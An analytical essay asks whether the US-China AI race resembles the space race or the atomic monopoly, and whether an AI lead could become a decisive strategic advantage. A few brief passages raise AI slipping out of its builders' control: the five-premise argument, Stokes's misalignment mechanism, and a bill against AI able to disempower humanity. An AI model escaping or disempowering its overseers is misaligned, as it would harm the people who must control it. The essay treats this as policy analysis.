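# Is the AI race like the space race? Successive milestones, a decisive breakthrough and the fear of lock-in

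## The question, the rivals and the terms

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) sets out federal measures to keep the United States ahead of other countries, above all China, in artificial intelligence (AI). Three officials signed it in July 2025: Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They begin by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it and its allies must win "just like we won the space race".

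The comparison leaves open what counts as winning. The Soviet Union put the first human into space, the United States put the first people on the Moon, and then neither country sent anyone farther for decades. Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark*, called the contest inconclusive. People who say that America won are treating the Moon landing as the milestone that counted.

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio describe victory in AI in several ways, but name no equivalent of the Moon landing. In their introduction, the winner is the country with "the largest AI ecosystem", roughly the biggest network of companies, chips, models and users, because it will set the world's standards. Two pages later, they say America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world and also lead in using them. Elsewhere they want allies to build on American technology. A country could easily have the most powerful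 model but few foreign customers, or the reverse. The executive order that commissioned the plan, which the Federal Register (2025) printed in January of that year, commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", an ongoing aim with no defined endpoint.

If the AI race is a long series of milestones, the United States can lose one to China and carry on, as it did after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. If a single breakthrough could give one country or company lasting dominance, coming second may be an irreversible disaster, and risks that would otherwise look reckless start to look acceptable.

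### Two pictures of the race

A staged race has many milestones, each worth something, and a rival who loses one can still win the next. In a football league, for example, a team that loses a match gets no points for it but plays the next one on the same terms. In a single-prize race, almost all the value goes to whoever reaches one goal first. Two inventors working on the same device are in such a race if the first to file gets the patent. The one who files a day later gets almost nothing, despite having done nearly the same work.

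The pictures differ in how the value is spread over the milestones, and also in whether losing one milestone hurts a rival's chances at the next. The second difference is easy to overlook, but much of the dispute about AI depends on it. If a football league let each winner take the loser's best player, there would still be a match every week, each worth the same points, but the season would effectively be decided after a few rounds. A contest can appear to have many stages and still behave like a race for a single prize, because early wins make later ones more likely.

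Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that Washington is wrong to treat AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". He sees competition in many areas at once: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres behind them, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the building of AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically carry over to the others, so the two countries could end up leading in different areas. In an earlier piece with Jim Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he counted five separate races, including a "race to the bottom".

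Parallel contests differ slightly from successive ones, but both offer the reassurance that one defeat does not settle everything. They also share a weakness. If leading in models also made a country better at running factories, designing chips and planning wars, Kahl's separate races would become a single race.

Kahl counts the space race among the contests with one finish line. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), do the same in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, where they treat the flag on the Moon as a clear end. The plan's critics and its signatories thus see the space race in much the same way, as a contest that somebody won. But the series of Soviet and American firsts better fits the picture of a race in stages.

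### Three claims in one word

Sam Roggeveen directs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. For most of 2025, he was uneasy about the word "race". In the institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he wrote that the word suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner. Arguments about AI often slide from one of these ideas to the next, so it helps to separate the claims that there is a race, that it has a finish line, and that its result is permanent.

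There is a race if at least two sides are trying to get ahead of each other at the same thing. Whether the United States and China are in one is disputed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to evidence that the American story of a race may rest on misreadings of China's priorities, and notes that some of the people spreading it want government contracts or looser regulation. According to the CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Selina Xu argue that American firms are distracted by human-level AI while China pursues applications it can use soon. If they are right, the two countries have different goals. In a speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), China's president, Xi Jinping, says that AI should not be "a solo performance by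 a single country", though a leader might say that whether or not he was racing. A race between companies is harder to deny. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by Roggeveen, describes the Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of the American ones.

A race need not have a finish line. Two supermarkets on the same street may compete for customers for thirty years without either winning decisively. Arbel and Tokson think AI is like this, especially military AI, which they describe as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that having AI is a matter of degree and that no single threshold brings a decisive advantage.

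A race can have a finish line without its result being permanent. An inventor who wins a patent holds it for about twenty years, and then anyone may make the device. The race to build the atomic bomb had a finish line and a real prize, since, as Roggeveen points out, the Second World War would surely have gone differently if the Soviet Union, Japan or Nazi Germany had built the bomb first. But Wang notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly, and Roggeveen finds it less clear that coming second, or even third or fourth, mattered as much in the Cold War.

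Arbel and Tokson argue that coming first in the AI race would not by itself make the win permanent. The winner would have to use its advantage to disable the loser for good, by conquering it, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to force lasting subordination. They think that officials who are steering towards this outcome owe the public an open debate.

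They allow one possible exception, an AI good enough to improve itself, whose gains would then compound. They doubt that even this would give a durable lead, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still set limits. Wang allows for the same possibility. He is sceptical of a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, unless it takes hold at once. The self-improving case also shows that a lead could become permanent without any finish line, since it might grow a little each month until rivals could no longer catch up.

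Separating these claims changes how we read the evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", according to The Hill's report on the Action Plan. The model was good evidence of a race but no evidence of a finish line. It was also some evidence against a permanent lead, because a rival that had been behind had just gained ground.

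### Where the finish line might be

People who believe in a finish line usually put it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In practice, writers use "AGI" for both. The Cipher Brief piece equates AGI with the ability to replace human cognitive labour, while Kahl and Mitre describe it as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans, which is a much higher standard.

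Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, questions the idea of a decisive breakthrough in a column copied on the Longterm Wiki. He asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived if models improve gradually and the crossing is not obvious. He also asks what would put the winner in a categorically different position if both countries reached AGI, perhaps six months apart. Anyone who expects a decisive breakthrough needs a specific answer to the second question. Pointing to how impressive AGI would be doesn't answer it, since the runner-up would have AGI too.

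The vocabulary was further complicated on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". "We don’t want to hear artificial because it’s not artificial," he said that morning, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that federal law already gives to AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, this very broad definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. It would seem to include the software that suggests films on a streaming service.

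*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) observed that Trump was taking over an existing term of art. Members of Congress were using it in the old sense that same month. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills on 23 and 24 September to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. Neither bill has become law. The order doesn't change any statute either, which only Congress can do, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). So when Trump told a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", he was claiming, in his government's terms, to lead in AI, but a listener who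 knew only the older meaning might have concluded that the race was over.

### Who is racing

The competing states are the United States and China, and the competing companies are those that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Kahl names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the American side, and DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models and Moonshot AI with its Kimi series on the Chinese side. All of them need compute, the computing power available to train and run AI. By Kahl's figures, American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's compute and Chinese firms around ten per cent.

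A company's lead is not automatically its state's lead, even if it is natural to speak of these companies as national teams. The American government neither owns nor runs the leading models. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, Trump credited the country's position to "the enormous talent and innovation of our AI industry". Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the order also provides for the government to get access to new models first. A state that already commanded its companies' technology would hardly need such a provision. Oversight also rests largely on the companies' consent. In early December 2026 they met government officials to discuss the internal controls and outside auditors they had promised in a September accord. Trump had praised that accord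 as self-regulation, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

A state's lead also depends on keeping the technology from the other side, which is also mostly up to private companies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on, so anyone can download and modify it. The Action Plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. Closed models also leak. Through distillation, a follower can catch up cheaply by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without seeing the stronger model's weights. Arbel and Tokson add that AI models sit in networked data centres owned by private companies, which makes them easier targets for spies than nuclear secrets in classified government facilities.

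A country can have the world's best AI laboratory while its army, civil service and hospitals hardly use the laboratory's products. Kahl and Mitre count the integration of AI into national security organisations and into the economy as separate races, and consider the American position in them far more precarious than in the sprint for AGI. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio concede part of this, writing that the bottleneck is slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the supply of models.

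In China too, companies' aims differ from the state's. The Cipher Brief piece describes fierce commercial competition that Washington often mistakes for a single state-directed effort. Alibaba released Qwen openly to bring customers to its cloud business, DeepSeek released its models to attract research talent, and MiniMax earns roughly 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Beijing may well benefit from these strategies, but none of them is a plan for national victory.

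Governments ran both sides of the space race. If a single AI breakthrough did bring lasting dominance, a company would probably be the first to control that breakthrough, and what happened next would depend on how far its government could command the company.

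## What the space race and the atomic monopoly show

The Soviet Union won most of the famous firsts in space. The United States reached only the last of the six milestones below first, yet American officials now cite the whole contest as a victory.

| Milestone | Date | Winner | What the loser did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite, Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | Soviet Union | Launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958 |
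| First object to reach the Moon, Luna 2 | September 1959 | Soviet Union | Hit the Moon with a broken probe in 1962 and a working one in July 1964 |
| First person in space, Yuri Gagarin | 12 April 1961 | Soviet Union | Put John Glenn in orbit in February 1962 |
| First spacewalk, Alexei Leonov | 18 March 1965 | Soviet Union | Ed White's spacewalk followed on 3 June 1965 |
| First soft landing on the Moon, Luna 9 | 3 February 1966 | Soviet Union | Landed Surveyor 1 on 2 June 1966 |
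| First people on the Moon, Apollo 11 | 20 July 1969 | United States | Never landed anyone, but launched the first space station in 1971 |

Any such list depends on who draws it up. A longer one would include the first successful weather satellite, the first docking of two spacecraft and the first flight of people around the Moon, all of them American. Losing one milestone rarely stopped a country from competing for the next. The Americans repeated four of the five Soviet feats within a year.

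Sputnik hardly affected America's ability to compete, because the United States had been holding back. People who call a Chinese AI model a "Sputnik moment" tend to leave this out. In September 1956, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a history of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, an army rocket climbed 682 miles, high enough to put a satellite into orbit. The administration had given the satellite job to a separate navy project, partly to share the data with foreign scientists and partly to avoid slowing the missile programmes. Time's *Reach for the Stars*, a 1958 profile of the army's chief rocket designer, Wernher von Braun, says his general ordered him to check personally that the top stage of the 1956 rocket was not live. After Sputnik the government changed its mind, and von Braun's team launched Explorer 1 just 84 days after getting permission.

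Losing in space also made the Americans try harder, and it brought them money and political attention. Eisenhower thought the alarm over Sputnik was overdone, but he agreed to spend more on defence than he believed necessary. In 1958 Congress created a civilian space agency, NASA. This differs from a league where the winner takes the loser's best player, so that each defeat makes the next one more likely.

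### A finish line that Kennedy chose

Eight days after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy (1961), in his *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson where the United States could beat the Soviets. He suggested a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing on the Moon, a rocket that would take a man there and back, or any other programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Kennedy was looking for a race the United States could win, and the Moon landing was one of several candidates. About a week earlier, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, he had put off a decision on a Moon landing because estimates of more than $20 billion seemed too high.

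To the experts, the American chances seemed better on the harder tasks. NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, saw no chance of winning with a space laboratory, since Soviet flights had already shown that the Soviets could build one, but some chance of winning with a trip around the Moon. Von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, rated the chance of winning with a landing as "excellent". The likely explanation is that a Moon mission needed a larger rocket than either side had, which cancelled much of the Soviet head start. Sputnik 2 had needed at least 500,000 pounds of thrust. In *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958), Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee estimated that taking a man to the Moon and back would need an engine with one or two million pounds.

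Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, replied on 28 April that with a strong effort the United States could "conceivably" be first around the Moon and first to land there by 1966 or 1967. He added that the country was already ahead in satellites for communications, weather, navigation and mapping. Kennedy could have declared that one of these was the real race and that America was winning it. The satellites were useful, but they would not have drawn as much public attention as a Moon landing.

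On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing before the decade was out. "No single space project in this period will be more impressive to mankind," he said (quoted in DPLA's *International Politics*). The JFK Library (2020) describes the goal as a way to focus and mobilise a lagging space effort. After Apollo 11 much of the reason to race disappeared. Richard Nixon turned down a plan for a lunar base and a mission to Mars, and the last astronauts left the Moon in 1972.

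Politicians could also claim the lead well before the race was over. In July 1964 an American probe sent back pictures before crashing into the Moon. The next day Johnson (1964), by then president, declared in *Remarks Following a Briefing With Space Scientists* that the United States had "achieved fully the leadership". The Soviet Union later made the first spacewalk and the first soft landing on the Moon.

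Some writers want America to set a goal for AI as Kennedy did for space. The Cipher Brief's *America's Moonshot Moment in AI*, an opinion piece from before the Action Plan, takes his speech as its model and argues that races need a finish line. It would measure victory by how far Americans adopt AI, with targets such as curing cancer within a decade. Such targets might well focus effort, as the Moon did, but China could reach them too and would lose nothing if America got there first. A government can choose a finish line because it mobilises people, even if crossing it gives the winner no power over the loser.

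### The fear of control from space

Many of the people running the space race saw it as more than a harmless series of firsts. On 7 January 1958 Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that whoever won the race for outer space would be "masters of infinity" with "total control over the earth". He considered this race more important than the one to build ballistic missiles.

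Johnson's motives were mixed. The Space Review reports that an aide, George Reedy, had urged him to "plunge heavily" into the issue, telling him that the race for control of the universe had started and that, for once, good politics and statesmanship were close together. But Texas Standard reports that Johnson came to believe the claim. The LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025) records that a week after the speech he called for more weapons but also for Eisenhower to sponsor a United Nations effort to control space, so he hadn't concluded that America had to seize space for itself whatever it took.

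Most Americans who worried about Sputnik feared that a rocket able to orbit a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. But Air Force generals had a theory of how space could decide a war. The Air Force had started a lunar base programme by January 1958, and at the end of that month Brigadier General Homer Boushey told an audience in Washington that "he who controls the Moon controls the earth". *He Who Controls the Moon Controls the Earth* (2015), a space historian's essay on the speech, sets out his reasoning. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States first, missiles from an American base on the Moon would hit back about 48 hours later. If it fired at the Moon first, the Americans there would see the rockets coming and retaliate. Boushey reasoned that the Soviet Union would be destroyed either way, so it could never attack. He also noted that the Moon's weak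 gravity would let a base catapult its missiles into space without a visible rocket flame. That would also have helped in a surprise attack, although the published excerpts of his speech don't mention one.

Other officers made similar claims. General Thomas White, the Air Force's chief of staff, said in *Space Control and National Security* that the ability to control space "could ultimately approach absolute deterrence". Asked whether he meant controlling other countries' access to space, he compared it to a naval blockade. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, describes the Army's Project Horizon, a 1959 plan for a Moon outpost for up to twelve men. Construction could begin as early as 1964, with a priority like that of the Manhattan Project. The planners warned that if "hostile forces are permitted to arrive first", they could keep the Americans off the Moon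 altogether.

Lieutenant General Donald Putt's testimony to Congress unintentionally exposed a weakness in this argument, which is that taking the Moon can't settle anything if there is always higher ground. According to Time's *A Shot at the Moon*, he said that control of the Moon was only a first step towards stations on far more distant planets, from which one might control the Moon. He still said that no other nation should get a military capability on the Moon first.

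The technical case was also poor. The science advisers explained in March 1958 that an object released from a satellite doesn't fall, because it keeps moving along the same orbit. To drop a bomb straight down, the satellite would have to carry a rocket about as powerful as an intercontinental missile. A small push would also bring the bomb down, but it would spiral in slowly, and it would have to be launched from a moving platform halfway around the world. They concluded that the earth was "the best weapons carrier". The Moon was worse, since a missile from there would take about two days to arrive, compared with roughly half an hour for one fired from the ground. Submarines soon provided what Boushey wanted, a force that could survive an attack and strike back, at far lower cost.

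*The Province of All Mankind* argues that political and ethical objections hurt the more ambitious military space projects as much as cost and technical trouble did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Our Space Policy Evolved* (1962) complained that the case for an urgent military effort in space "was outvoted". In January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans military bases on the Moon. It is hard to say how much the treaty prevented, because governments probably find it easier to give up weapons that would have been clumsy anyway. The military uses of space that lasted, such as reconnaissance and communications, were open to both sides.

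The generals' mistake shows that serious people with access to secret information can believe for years in a decisive breakthrough whose mechanism doesn't work. They were wrong about one particular technology, so their mistake doesn't show that every fear of such a breakthrough is unfounded. It should also make anyone cautious about citing the space race as proof that such races are harmless, because many participants would not have called it harmless at the time.

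Von Braun had argued that a space station armed with bombs might let one nation virtually control the earth. In 1958 he told Time that missiles were only interim weapons, because both the United States and the Soviet Union had them. "The ultimate weapon," he said, "is what the other fellow doesn't have." By that definition, the atomic bomb was an ultimate weapon for four years after 1945, while only the United States had it.

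### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American atomic monopoly lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It is the closest case in modern history to a decisive technological breakthrough between great powers. The bomb was decisive against Japan, which surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union.

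For most of those years the United States had very few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948. Each took a team roughly two days to assemble by hand, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe.

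Some American officers and commentators wanted to strike before Moscow had a bomb, but President Truman never adopted the idea. NSC 68, the government's main strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and because an atomic attack alone would probably not force a surrender. The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, that year after he talked publicly about bombing Soviet atomic sites.

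Threats didn't get Truman very far either. In June 1948 Stalin cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin, although the Americans had the atomic bomb and he didn't. The bombers Truman sent to Britain were of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, but these ones couldn't carry atomic weapons. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. The American monopoly didn't stop him from starting the blockade, though it may have made him more careful, since he didn't shoot down the supply planes.

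Washington also tried to turn its lead into a permanent settlement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no country could veto punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union had little reason to accept, because it would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. It proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones. Washington refused because it wanted guarantees before disarming.

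Meanwhile, Soviet spies were shortening the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for that bomb. Perhaps the most valuable secret was that a bomb was possible, and Soviet scientists knew that after Hiroshima even without spies.

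The next breakthrough, the hydrogen bomb, brought an even shorter monopoly. The United States tested the first one in November 1952, using a device far too large for any aircraft. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller design that got part of its power from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb. The gap was nine months or three years, depending on which test counts, compared with four years for the atomic bomb. Axios called what followed a "decades-long stalemate".

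All this is evidence against the idea that a big enough invention automatically brings dominance, but it has limits. Truman chose restraint, and a more ruthless leader might not have. The monopoly also ended just as the stockpile, which had reached about 170 bombs by mid-1949, was becoming large enough to exploit. If the Soviet test had come in 1953, as American intelligence expected, the United States would by then have had several hundred bombs, perhaps more than a thousand, and no rival able to retaliate with its own.

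### How well the comparisons fit AI

The space race is the more popular comparison, partly because its milestones were easy to see. Sputnik broadcast on two frequencies that ordinary receivers could pick up. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, argues that clear milestones such as reaching orbit gave the public closure, while progress in AI is continuous and diffuse, so it is harder to declare a winner. Atomic tests were less visible than space launches, but they could still be detected. Stalin did not announce his first test, and the Americans learned of it because one of their aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. An AI company could use a much better model internally for months without leaving a similar physical trace. This makes it harder to know who is ahead, so it is easier for each side to fear the worst.

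AI also differs in who builds it, since private companies lead. In 1956 the American government could stop its best rocket team from launching a satellite by ordering it not to. A president who asked one AI company to hold back today would have to ask its American competitors too, or one of them would take its place. Truman could decide by himself what to do with the atomic monopoly, whereas a president today might first have to find out that a company had made the breakthrough.

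AI is closer to the bomb than to the Moon landing in how much usable power it provides. The landing mainly brought prestige, which Johnson valued because he expected other countries to align themselves with whoever looked like the long-run winner. The space race also had practical benefits, but enthusiasts overstate them. *America's Moonshot Moment in AI* credits it with Teflon, which a DuPont chemist had discovered in 1938. A better AI model is useful in itself to both companies and armies. It may even be more usable than the bomb, because a country can use it every day without starting a war.

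The most important comparison is whether one step speeds up the next. In space it did, up to a point. Johnson told Kennedy that the country could not "leapfrog" the exploration of the Moon, because the knowledge it brought was essential for greater successes later. But the early Soviet lead did not grow. It rested on very powerful rockets, which *Eisenhower for Our Time* says the Soviets needed because they hadn't yet learned to build small instruments and light alloys. Building bigger rockets did not help them learn. About ten years after Sputnik, Johnson boasted that the weight America could put into orbit had risen from scarcely 100 pounds to 285,000.

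The hydrogen bomb is a harder test, because each one needs an atomic bomb to set it off. The United States built the atomic bomb first, so it had a head start on the hydrogen bomb and built that first too, but its lead shrank. Having the atomic bomb made the hydrogen bomb possible, but it didn't make American physicists think any faster than Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb by then.

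People who fear a decisive breakthrough reply that AI, unlike rockets and atomic bombs, might help to build its own successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Scott observes that each AI innovation builds on earlier ones, and he takes this continuous cycle as a reason to doubt that there is a finish line. But if the cycle runs faster for whoever is ahead, a lead of a few months could grow. Axios considers the American edge largely meaningless because new ideas in AI spread so quickly. The history of rockets and bombs can't settle this disagreement, since neither technology could help to improve itself.

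## When a technological lead becomes decisive

A growing lead in AI could still leave the follower safe if the leader could not use it to make the follower obey. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sets a very high standard for a decisive lead, defining a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

People often apply the term "decisive strategic advantage" to much smaller advantages. A first-mover advantage is any benefit from being first. A company that releases the best model in spring may win customers who stay for years, but it can't control what they do. Military superiority means that a state would probably win a war, but that isn't always enough to get what it wants. The United States is far stronger than North Korea and still couldn't stop it from building nuclear weapons. A monopoly means sole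 possession, and the United States had one on atomic bombs for four years without dominating the Soviet Union. A country could also have a decisive strategic advantage without a monopoly. If two rivals had nuclear missiles, but only one had a shield that stopped every missile, that country could dictate terms to the other.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of advantage. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without affecting their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. Only a strategic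 monopoly comes close to Bostrom's standard.

Suppose a state could destroy its rival's army within a month but could never occupy the country. It lacks a decisive strategic advantage if the loser can rebuild its army and ignore the winner's orders. If the winner can destroy whatever the loser builds, with little loss to itself, it may not need to occupy anything. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, and that it might require being safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. If two states can destroy each other, neither has a decisive strategic advantage.

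Suppose a state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in an afternoon without losing a city, but its leaders would never do it. It would still have a decisive advantage over that rival by Bostrom's definition, which concerns what a state is able to do. The rival would be right to worry, since the next leader might think differently. The definition is harder to apply if the generals would refuse the order, because a state that can't get its own forces to act isn't really able to act. Truman's restraint after 1945 isn't a clear example of a state choosing not to use such an advantage, since his government also doubted that an atomic attack would work.

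The word "complete" makes the standard even harder to meet. Even if the United States could disarm China, Russia and six other nuclear-armed states would remain, although some of them are allies. According to the EA Forum entry, the standard also depends on what competitors have, so a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm armies with an AI nearly as good.

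### The argument in five steps

The case for a decisive breakthrough needs five premises:

1. One country or company builds AI well beyond anything its rivals have.
2. Its lead grows, or at least lasts long enough to use.
3. It can turn the lead into power over its rivals.
4. The rivals can't stop it in time.
5. It keeps control of its own AI.

If all five premises are true, that country or company gains a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 33 per cent chance. A one-in-three chance of world domination is still alarming, but people often discuss the race as if that outcome were certain.

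The premises are also in tension. A sudden jump in ability gives rivals less time to react, but it also gives the winner less time to learn how to control what it has built. If control fails and the rest of the argument holds, the breakthrough is still decisive, but the AI benefits rather than its builder.

Whether anyone gains a useful lead and keeps it depends largely on how fast followers catch up and how much AI speeds up its own development. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a report on when early leads in AGI become durable economic dominance and when they bring only temporary gains. Even a country with a large and lasting lead would still have to use it for the lead to be decisive.

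### Turning a lead into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the arrival of AGI for granted and considers what it would do to the balance of power between the United States and China. Stokes describes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment, roughly what people around the world read and believe
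- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI pursues aims that its makers didn't intend
- political effects that follow from the rest

Some of these can reduce a country's power as well as increase it. Losing control of an AI would hurt the country that built it, perhaps before any other. The political effects could also hurt that country, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact and prevent social breakdown.

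He warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country with AGI would still need to find valuable tasks that the AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this would be unworkable. For example, an AI that could run a port perfectly would be no use to a country whose dockers kept it out, and not much use if the dockers' wages were low.

Most of these mechanisms would also take years. A government would have to tax the extra growth and spend the revenue on ships and missiles, which would give rivals time to respond. The fear of a decisive breakthrough therefore rests mainly on new weapons. In a February 2025 RAND paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five hard national security problems that AGI could create. The first is that "decisive wonder weapons" might emerge suddenly and give whoever had them a significant first-mover advantage, and the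 second is a broader shift in the global balance of power.

The political scientist James Fearon answers them in his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He thinks neither problem is likely enough to justify an all-out race or a pre-emptive attack, and worries more about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons. His simplest argument is that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories. An army would then have to learn to use the drones, which involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. AI could speed up much of this, but if a weapon takes three years to build and deploy, rivals have that much warning.

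Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation at once, and suggest that a country with sole possession of it might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out nuclear weapons. Unlike the Aztecs, who could not strike Spain, China could destroy American cities even if it lost every battle.

### What it would take to cancel nuclear deterrence

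Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could inflict its worst damage on the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can skip that step, so even a losing side can inflict unbearable damage. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. He compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country fighting for its survival will probably accept more risk than one that merely wants to expand.

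If he is right, AI could double a country's economy and transform its army without letting it conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, the leading country would need either to destroy practically all of the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. The table sets out what each option would involve and possible replies, which draw largely on Fearon.

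| What protects the rival | What the leader's AI would have to achieve | What the rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Make the ocean "transparent", then sink every submarine at about the same time | Use decoys, or keep some submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai |
| Mobile missile launchers | Track every launcher and hit it before it moves | Add launchers and decoys, and move them at random |
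| Command systems | Break in and block the order to fire, then destroy the weapons before the rival repairs the damage | Cut the systems off from outside networks, and send orders with printed random codes |
| The ability to get warheads through | Intercept practically all of them | Use missiles that change course, nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs |

A leader that chose to strike first would have to destroy the submarines and the mobile launchers at about the same time. If it had to sink ten submarines and had an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each, it would sink all ten only about 60 per cent of the time, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, it would miss at least one submarine about one time in ten. No government could rehearse the attack on the real target, so it would also have to trust its AI's estimate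 of the odds. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer once the defender adds enough decoys.

The chances might not be independent, though. One new kind of sensor could expose every submarine at once. People who fear wonder weapons have this kind of breakthrough in mind, and multiplying today's odds can't rule it out.

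The disagreement is partly about what we can assume a superintelligence could do. Fearon objects that if people can credit it with any power that physics allows, they can always suppose it would overcome any defence, which leaves nothing to discuss. He prefers to start with what it couldn't do. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose his route of attack, no AI can know the route until the order goes out. He makes one large exception, for AI that could control people's minds, and admits he has no answer to it.

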